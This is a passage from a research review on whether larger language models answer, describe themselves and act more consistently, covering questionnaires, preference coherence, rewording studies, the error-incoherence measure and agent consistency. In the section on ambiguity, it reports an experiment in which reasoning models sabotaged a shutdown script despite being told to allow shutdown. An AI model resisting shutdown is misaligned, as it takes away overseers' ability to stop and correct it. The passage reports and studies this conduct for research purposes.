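Conversation history reduced variability in the four largest models and increased it in the rest. Across all 23 models, the change in variability had a correlation of −0.51 with size (p = 0.013). Rewording showed a weaker, opposite tendency. It increased variability beyond the effect of reordering in the four largest models (p < 0.01) but not significantly in the others, and the correlation with size was 0.39 (p = 0.067).

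The p values for the four largest models are weak evidence about other large models. For the effect of history in this group, Tosato and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements. With only four pairs, one per model, the two-sided test cannot give a p value below 0.125, so the researchers must have counted smaller units, probably individual questionnaire items. Their result shows that the effect recurs across items in these four models, which come from just two developers.

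Reasoning before answering made most models less consistent. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, variability rose with the amount of reasoning. Models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families also varied more with reasoning switched on. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model justifies its answer differently in each run and so reaches different conclusions. Random sampling may also contribute, because these experiments ran at temperature 0.6 and a long chain of reasoning involves many more random word choices than a bare rating.

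### Models that play a character

Users often tell a model to play a character, or persona. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas that specified a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance. The models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about everyday topics. GPT-4o judged which traits the written texts expressed. Its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 100 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

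The researchers measured inconsistency as the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. The score is 0 if every response has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. If a model seems happy in nine responses out of ten and sad in the other, its score is 0.47. The table shows how consistently three Llama models expressed a happy or sad mood. Lower scores mean greater consistency.

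| What the persona specified | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Occupation | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Personality | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Political stance | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Larger models were more consistent in the mood they expressed when the persona did not specify one. When it did, even the smallest model was perfectly consistent, so larger models could not score higher. The three models come from different releases, so changes in training may explain some of the trend.

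Size predicts consistency poorly when the models come from different families. Ministral and the middle Llama model both have 8 billion parameters, but Ministral scored 0.26 for an assigned mood and the Llama model scored 0.07. Qwen2.5 has fewer than half as many parameters as the largest Llama model, yet the two were almost equally consistent in expressing an assigned occupation (0.21 and 0.23), personality (0.25 and 0.27) or political stance (0.41 and 0.40).

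An earlier study, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), also found differences between families. It ranked simulated characters by how strongly they expressed personal values and tested whether the ranking stayed the same when the topic of conversation changed. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi, and all of them were less stable than people.

Consistency also depends on the task. Reusens and colleagues found that it was highest in questionnaires, essays and social media posts. In chat, models did not express assigned traits significantly more consistently than traits the persona left unspecified. A model that describes its character consistently in a questionnaire may therefore show little of it in conversation.

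### Self-reports and observed behaviour

Models that are not playing a character show a similar gap. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their behaviour. Earlier comparisons used personality tests designed for people, so a mismatch might only have shown that human traits are the wrong ones to measure in models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests.

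Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each of the 300 items 30 times at temperature 1, with a new conversation for every answer. 240 of the items required a rating from 1 to 5, and a statistical analysis of the ratings narrowed these items to 100, which measure five traits. *Responsiveness* means adapting to the user, and *deference* means staying within the request and withholding judgement. *Guardedness* is caution about doubtful requests, *boldness* is originality and confidence, and *verbosity* is adding unrequested material.

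The scales were highly reliable. Items on the same scale agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15. Contreras kept the wording fixed, started afresh for every item and averaged many answers, so the correlations show that models kept their positions relative to one another. PERSIST measured how much individual answers varied when the order or wording of the items changed, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

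To observe behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary requests, such as explaining the internet to a ten-year-old, and collected 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
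| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports put it nearly two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it a little below average, but people rated it among the most guarded models.

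Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the whole gap. Contreras estimates that, with ratings this noisy, even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but the observed average was 0.09. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet its correlation with self-report was slightly negative. Verbosity is a possible exception, although with 25 models its true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

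Self-reports also depend on the form of the question. The other 60 items described a situation and asked the model to choose what it would do. Scores from these items had almost no correlation with ratings of direct statements about the same tendencies (−0.07 on average). Contreras therefore allows that models may have a particular way of answering questionnaires, in which case the gap reflects the change of format as well as inaccurate self-description.

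Agreement between a model's self-reports and another language model's ratings is not strong confirmation either. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras suggests that models may learn a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

These comparisons concern trait levels, so they don't show whether a model whose self-descriptions vary a lot also behaves unpredictably. The closest evidence comes from *Stable Personas*, which found that self-ratings stayed almost constant during a conversation while observers saw strongly marked personas weaken. PERSIST's trend with size is therefore evidence that larger models describe themselves more consistently, but only weak evidence that they behave more consistently.

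### Size and self-description within developers

Contreras also grouped the models by approximate size and found no significant differences in self-reported traits. With so few models in each group, the test could have missed sizeable differences.

The study includes what Contreras calls size ladders from four developers, but these are only rough comparisons of size. DeepSeek's pair is a general model and a reasoning model, whose sizes are not clearly different. Google's group mixes Gemini and Gemma models, and Anthropic's smallest model comes from an earlier generation than its other two. The next table leaves out DeepSeek and lists the other three groups from largest to smallest. The order is presumed, because most of the sizes are secret. Scores are in standard deviations from the average of all 25 models.

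| Model | Responsiveness | Deference | Guardedness | Boldness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.42 | −1.98 | −1.34 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.56 | 1.55 | −2.54 | −1.64 | −0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.61 | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | −0.74 | 0.75 | −0.91 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.66 | −1.00 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.70 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.40 | −3.72 |
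| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | −0.86 | 1.20 | −2.14 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.95 | −1.32 | 1.49 | 0.93 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.79 | −0.72 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.53 |

No trait rises or falls steadily with size in all three groups. In each group, the smallest model's questionnaire answers indicate more boldness and deference than the largest model's. But if size had no effect and the five traits were independent, the chance would still be more than one in three that at least two traits differed between the smallest and largest models in the same direction in all three groups.

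Human raters did not confirm the self-reported difference in boldness. They rated GPT-5.4 as bolder than Nano and Opus as bolder than Haiku, the reverse of the self-reports, and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma almost identical scores. In some cases, the developer seems to matter more than size. For example, all three Claude models describe themselves as unusually responsive, deferential and unguarded.

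### Choices between outcomes

Another way to study a model's self-described values is to make it choose between two states of the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often a model will choose x over y:

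P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of values can fit all three preferences.

The fit improved steadily from weaker to stronger models, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but they plot most of their trends against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their evidence is therefore more directly about capability than parameter count. A model's ability to handle the question format may also affect the results. For example, a weak model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent between all outcomes once the researchers average over both orders of the options.

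Small models can now do well on this test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted values predicted 93.6% of new choices by the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They predicted 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, and the average across seven models was 94.4%.

A model that chooses consistently within a fixed list of outcomes may not do so when those outcomes are altered. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 of the outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to one of these statements, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement. A ladder passed the test against a given statement only if the model chose each version at least as often as every worse one. The table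 gives the pass rates for the three GPT-5.4 models and how often each model chose the better of two versions shown side by side.

| Model | Reasoning | Ladder comparisons passed | Better version chosen side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 99.2% |
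| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 99.4% |

The medium-sized model passed most often, and reasoning helped all three models, in contrast to its effect on questionnaire answers in PERSIST. Two small models without reasoning, Ministral (3 billion parameters, 58.2%) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion, 60.0%), did about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with size. Scores on their side-by-side comparisons do improve with size within the GPT-5.4 family, but all are so high that the differences are small.

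A drop from 50% to 48% is enough to fail the ladder test, but a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, yet only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend as the outcomes improved across the seven versions, the lowest share of any model. (It had also written the ladders, though another model checked them.) A high pass rate can therefore reflect firm preferences that small improvements don't overturn, as well as sensitivity to small differences between outcomes.

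Real choices about tasks offer a check on hypothetical ones. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues, but this study also compared models by capability, not parameter count.

Some inconsistency in forced choices may come from indifference. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a model without a preference must still name an option, so trivial details of the prompt may decide its answer. They cite an experiment in which researchers added a neutral option and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The same problem could affect questionnaire items on which a model has no settled tendency.

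To avoid this, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times and let models explain themselves or decline to choose. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that had received further training on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, contradicted themselves much more often, even though this training does not change the number of parameters. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the narrow training data of two politically slanted versions, consistency returned to the level of the original model.

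## Repeated and reworded questions: how the choice of measure changes the answer

Researchers can test how consistently a model behaves, without relying on its description of itself, by asking it questions with a known right answer. They can reword a question, or ask it many times, and count how often the answer changes. Within a model family, larger models usually change their answers less often. Yet *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models are sometimes more incoherent. The two findings are compatible because they use measures that respond differently when a model gets more questions right.

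### Rewording a question

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models, including the six Qwen3 models mentioned earlier, on reworded questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. The researchers discarded any versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain the changes in their answers.

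The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong, or "not attempted" if a model declined a factual question. The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the rewordings. The *flip rate* is the share of the questions a model got right in the original wording that it then failed in most rewordings. (Jeong's flip rate is unrelated and counts reversals of opinion.) The table shows both rates as percentages for the Qwen3 models without step-by-step reasoning, with the flip rate in brackets.

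| Parameters (billions) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.1 (none right) | 21.9 (27.1) | 17.7 (16.0) | 23.3 (23.7) |
| 1.7 | 21.8 (72.7) | 23.1 (33.8) | 11.4 (7.9) | 11.9 (10.1) |
| 4 | 20.3 (47.1) | 19.0 (14.6) | 5.7 (3.2) | 7.3 (4.8) |
| 8 | 16.3 (61.3) | 15.7 (9.4) | 4.8 (3.5) | 8.4 (4.3) |
| 14 | 16.3 (48.0) | 11.7 (7.8) | 3.3 (2.5) | 5.6 (5.2) |
| 32 | 15.0 (32.6) | 13.7 (10.7) | 4.1 (3.2) | 6.2 (4.4) |

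On every benchmark except SimpleQA, the mismatch rate is far lower at 14 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. It then rises slightly at 32 billion. On the mathematics problems, most of the improvement comes before 4 billion. (The SimpleQA flip rates are unreliable because these models got only 11 to 50 questions right.)

Overall accuracy hides much of this variation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions right both in their original wording and by majority across rewordings, yet the label changed on 23% of questions. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Even the largest Qwen3 model got 65% of TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording but only 44% right in every wording.

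Faulty rewordings account for some of the remaining inconsistency in the strongest models. When the researchers kept only the GSM8K rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 4.1% to 2.9% for the largest Qwen3 model. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Filtering the rewordings therefore slightly widened the gap between model sizes.

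Training matters as well as size. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a mismatch rate of 13.7%, nearly three times that of the Qwen3 model of the same size and higher than that of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. *SCORE* (2025), which also studies how answers respond to changes in the input, concludes that size alone does not reliably predict consistency. On a mathematics benchmark, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was 1.7 points less consistent than the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But the largest model named in that comparison, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was the only one whose accuracy varied by less than 5% on every dataset.

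Step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen3 models more stable on average across the four benchmarks, but it made most models' questionnaire answers less stable in PERSIST. One likely reason is that a mathematics problem has a single right answer that different chains of reasoning can reach, unlike a question about one's own personality. The exception among the benchmarks was SimpleQA, where reasoning raised the largest model's mismatch rate from 15.0% to 20.5%.

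### Models that are always wrong

The smallest Qwen3 model has the lowest SimpleQA mismatch rate in the table, but it declined 90% of the questions and answered the rest wrongly. Since all wrong answers share one label, a model could name a different wrong person for every rewording of a question and still appear perfectly consistent. This is a *floor problem*, in which accuracy is so close to zero that a measure of correctness alone can barely vary.

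Declining to answer has a similar effect. Of the 13 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest SimpleQA mismatch rates, at 1.8% and 2.6%, and both declined at least 95% of the questions. GPT-4.1, which answered far more questions correctly than any other model, had a rate of 13.9%.

For models that sometimes guess, the SimpleQA figures mostly reflect the model's tendency to guess or decline. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a mismatch rate of 16.3%, but its flip rates imply that only about 2 of those 16 percentage points involved a right answer. In the rest, the model switched between guessing wrongly and declining. It declined 49% of the original questions, so it had many more opportunities to switch than a model that declines nearly everything.

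In the mathematics benchmarks, researchers can avoid part of the floor problem by comparing the numbers a model gives. The chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question produce different results is

1 − Σ Pᵢ²

where Pᵢ is the share of answers with result i. If a model gives eight different wrong numbers to eight versions, this is 0 when the only results are "right" and "wrong". When each number counts separately, it is 1 − 8 × (1/8)² = 0.875.

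The choice of measure affects how models compare. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 both have a disagreement score of 0.11 when only correctness counts. When the researchers compare the numerical answers, Llama 3 scores 0.45 and Qwen3 scores 0.19. Comparing the numerical answers also makes the trend with size steeper. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, disagreement on GSM8K falls from 0.42 to 0.11 on this measure, and from 0.23 to 0.09 when only correctness counts.

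A model that always chooses option 1 in a multiple-choice test is perfectly consistent, even when consistency is measured by comparing its actual answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. They measured consistency as the share of questions on which a model chose the same option in all six versions. Consistency had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters, and +0.79 among larger models.

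These correlations compare consistency with accuracy, so they do not show how consistency changes with size. The negative correlation may also be largely due to six models whose answers seem not to have depended on the questions. Their accuracies on each benchmark are within one percentage point of each other, for example 25% on HellaSwag and 27% on OpenBookQA, even though the models come from several developers. They would get such scores if they all chose the same option number every time. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat answers because they understand little of the question, but say this does not explain why the models that repeat their answers most are also wrong most often. Always choosing the same option would explain both the repetition and the errors.

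*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a less extreme case. On clinical questions, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency (0.85 to 0.89, depending on the dataset) and the lowest accuracy (33% to 44%). Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81) but more accurate (49% to 65%). A hospital that chose between these two models by consistency alone would pick the less accurate one.

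### Repeating the identical question

When the same prompt is repeated, the temperature setting has a large effect on how consistently a model answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), nine small models answered an average of 69% of multiple-choice questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. Medium-sized models reached the high nineties. The difference between the two groups fits the trend with size in the rewording studies, but the small models' scores more than halved when the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Repeatability scores from studies that used different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

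*EasyMath* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.98 between model size and run-to-run variation on mathematics problems, but this is based on only three models, ranging from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. With three points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The smallest and largest models, SmolLM2 and Gemma 3, also come from different developers.

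Recent commercial models still differ in how repeatable their answers are. Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 people from details such as age and party, in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. Each model made every prediction ten times at temperature 0.2. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on whether vaccines are safe and 0.77 on confidence in federal oversight of their safety.

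Part of this gap may come from the way alpha works:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement, which is the denominator in alpha, depends on how much a model's predictions vary from person to person. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree or strongly agree that vaccines are safe, and its predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. When the denominator is this small, even modest changes between runs lower alpha considerably, which can make a model look less repeatable. Much of the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns a ratio with the same weakness.

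### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know what kind of mistakes advanced AI systems will make. A system might consistently pursue a wrong goal, or it might fail unpredictably without pursuing any goal. To distinguish the two, they split a model's error much as Ward and colleagues split deviations from an ideal trait value:

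Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance, with both sums running over all questions:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

A value of 0 means the model repeats the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means every mistake departs from the model's average behaviour.

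For the multiple-choice tests, they collected 30 answers to each question, sampling three with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. The variance therefore combines a lack of repeatability with reactivity to context. They separated easy questions from hard ones by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about each.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and accuracy rose fastest with size on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a numerical method for finding the lowest point of a function. Increasing the size of these networks reduced bias faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose.

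Hägele and colleagues conclude from such results that failures of future systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their claim about size is more modest. In a summary revised after criticism, they describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent.

### How the ratio can rise while answers become steadier

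Graham and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that error-incoherence depends heavily on whether a model's most common answer is right. In the experiments on open-weight models, each answer is a single letter, which gets a probability of 1 while the other options get 0. Because the error formula takes logarithms and the logarithm of 0 is infinite, Hägele and colleagues replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹². They then averaged the answers with a geometric mean, which puts nearly all the probability on the most common letter.

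Let g be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that match the model's most common answer. To a close approximation, when one answer is clearly the most common,

Error = (1 − g)L

Bias² = (m − g)L

Variance = (1 − m)L

L is about 27.6, the negative natural logarithm of 10⁻¹², and cancels out of the ratio. For a single question this leaves

Error-incoherence = (1 − m) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model answers the same question nine times and is right eight times. The share of its most common answer (m) and the share of correct answers (g) are both 8/9, so its error-incoherence is (1/9) / (1/9) = 1.000, the maximum. A second model gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once. Its m is still 8/9, because it also departed from its usual answer once, but its g is 1/9, so its error-incoherence is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125. A third model that divides its nine answers equally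 among three options scores 0.940 on the full calculation, slightly less than the first model.

Over a whole test, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the denominator but not the numerator. If a larger model answers such questions correctly, the denominator shrinks, and the ratio can rise even if the larger model's answers vary less than the smaller model's. The next table illustrates this with two invented models that each answer 100 questions ten times.

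| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 50 | 10 |
| Questions with some right and some wrong answers | 50, right 8 times in 10 | 45, right 9 times in 10 |
| Questions with the right answer every time | 0 | 45 |
| Answers that depart from the usual one | 100 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 145 |
| Error-incoherence | 100/600 = 0.17 | 45/145 = 0.31 |

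The larger model changes its answer less than half as often, yet its error-incoherence is almost twice as high. Error-incoherence can also fall with size. If both models gave the same wrong answers to the same ten questions every time, and the larger one changed its answers less often on the other questions, a greater share of the larger model's errors would be systematic. This may be why error-incoherence fell on easy questions, where even small models made few systematic errors that larger ones could eliminate.

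Error-incoherence still depends on accuracy when the error is calculated with a different formula. Hägele and colleagues obtained similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences in place of logarithms. Consider a question on which a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Its Brier error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on that question it equals p, the model's accuracy.

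The rewording data in *Same Question, Different Answers* show a similar pattern. When the smallest Qwen3 model got a GSM8K problem wrong in its original wording, it solved at least one rewording 69% of the time, compared with 46% for the largest. On these fairly easy problems, the larger model's mistakes were more persistent. On SimpleQA, which is very hard for both, the figure was 0.3% for the smallest model and 5.0% for the largest. The smallest model almost never produced the right answer in any wording, so rewording rarely helped.

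### Four other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues then applied four common measures of variation to the original data. *Answer entropy* is higher when a model spreads its answers more evenly over the options. *Self-disagreement* is the chance that two answers to the same question differ. The *flip rate*, a term also used in other senses, is here the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one. The *lapse rate* is how often a model fails on questions it usually gets right. The table shows all four measures for the two models that answered one question nine times.

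| Measure | Eight right answers, one wrong | Eight identical wrong answers, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Self-disagreement | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Flip rate | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Lapse rate | 0.11 | does not apply |
| Error-incoherence | 1.000 | 0.125 |

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Graham and colleagues found the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on its hardest fifth. Error-incoherence on the MMLU questions was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. These comparisons cover only the smallest and largest models in each family, so they do not imply that the measures change steadily with size.

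This is good evidence that larger models in these families repeat their answers more reliably on such tests. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because answers have little room to vary when accuracy is near 100%, just as they do when a trait level is near the end of its scale. On a question without a right answer, a larger model's answers might vary just as much as a smaller model's.

### The authors' reply to earlier criticism

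Some objections to error-incoherence predate this re-analysis. A critique from February 2026, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, accepted the point about the broken model. He explained that the measure describes only the relative contribution of variance to error, not how often a model errs or how consistent its successful attempts are.

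Sohl-Dickstein replied that the case of the model with tiny variance would indeed be reassuring, because if the model ever pursued a goal its training had not given it, it would probably not pursue the same one each time. The original authors do not appear to have published a response to Graham and colleagues' analysis of how the ratio depends on accuracy.

The reply shows that the competing measures serve different purposes. Entropy, self-disagreement and the flip rate are useful for judging whether a model will give the same answer tomorrow. The lapse rate is more useful to someone who relies on a model for questions it normally handles well. Safety researchers can use error-incoherence to find out whether the remaining mistakes are repeated or scattered. In the example of eight right answers out of nine, the one mistake is a departure from the model's usual behaviour, and a score of 1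 describes it correctly. The score is misleading when readers take it to mean that the model as a whole is unpredictable.

An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* made that mistake more likely by calling the measure "incoherence", which the authors later changed to "error-incoherence".

In all their experiments, Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer. This finding is harder to explain by accuracy. Models were less accurate on the questions that needed more reasoning, so if accuracy explained the change, error-incoherence would tend to be lower on those questions, but it was higher. The researchers also split the answers to each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with more reasoning. This suggests that long reasoning makes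 mistakes more varied, whatever the effect of size.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a model with completely settled tendencies may give different answers to the same question. It may be indifferent between the options, as in the forced choices between outcomes described earlier. The question may also have several reasonable readings, as Graham and colleagues point out, and the model may adopt a different one each time.

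Graham and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an experiment in which reasoning models were told to allow themselves to be shut down, then worked through a series of problems. Many sabotaged the shutdown script, apparently to protect themselves. Other researchers later found that this behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models had probably resolved a conflict between the two instructions differently on different runs. Measuring only the variation between runs would not have revealed the conflict.

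Some of the switching on SimpleQA may occur because a model that does not know a fact has no clear reason to prefer guessing over declining, or the reverse. A small change of wording may then change which it does. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt how they will score wrong and missing answers. If the switching stopped, that would suggest it occurred because the original question left the choice open.

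Both causes could produce a misleading relation between size and consistency. A larger model's answers may vary more because it picks up a second reading of a question that a smaller model misses. A small model that tends to choose the first option may seem to have firm preferences where a larger one is visibly undecided. Graham and colleagues' clear, high-stakes questions reduce these problems, though they acknowledge that they have no independent test of whether a given question is free of them. Their choice of questions may also favour leading commercial models, whose developers train them to answer many such questions in a particular way.

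Researchers also need to separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between repeats. Any study that rewords a question and samples at a temperature above 0 measures both at once. In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three framings, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They collected 20 answers to each version and asked another model to group the answers by the position they took. With G for the group and V for the framing, they split the total entropy into two parts:

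H(G) = H(G | V) + I(G; V)

H(G | V) is the variation that remains when the framing stays the same, and I(G; V) is the extra variation from pooling the answers to all three framings. The leading commercial models took a single position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions. In models whose answers varied appreciably, including several with further training on narrow material, H(G | V) was several times I(G; V), so most of the variation that might have looked like sensitivity to tips and threats would have occurred without them.

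## Agents on long tasks: do larger models act more consistently?

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for example by searching files, editing code or issuing refunds. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for dozens of steps. The surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model has and in what form it receives their results.

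Researchers have found little evidence that larger models make more consistent agents. In the best comparison of models with known sizes, Llama agents with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were about equally consistent. Commercial models differ more in consistency, but their sizes are secret, and their harnesses or training could explain the differences.

### Consistent actions and consistent answers

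Two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different routes. The agent may find a customer's booking with a single search in one run and after five in another, which matters to anyone who pays for each step or has to check what the agent did. Small differences can also grow, because each action changes the model's next input.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured these differences on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each of six models attempted every task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

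Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tool use was in two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and creates an event, while another skips the calendar check, they differ by one change and their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average across all models and tasks was 0.87. Agreement on the details given to each tool, such as dates and search terms, was lower, at 0.69, and the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

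The variation in details had no significant relation to success. The order of tools mattered more. When a model's tool-order similarity on a task was at least 0.90, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% otherwise.

The smaller versions of OpenAI's models were at least as consistent as the full versions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 for the consistency of its tool sequence and GPT-4.1 scored 0.91, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.87. These differences are well within the margin of error. The least consistent model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, at 0.71.

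### Three sizes of Llama agent

Banerjee and Raichura studied much longer tasks, using 9,191 recorded attempts to fix bugs in real software. Their six agents ran on three sizes of Llama and three closed models. They developed the Behavioral Consistency Metric to compare attempts at different tasks.

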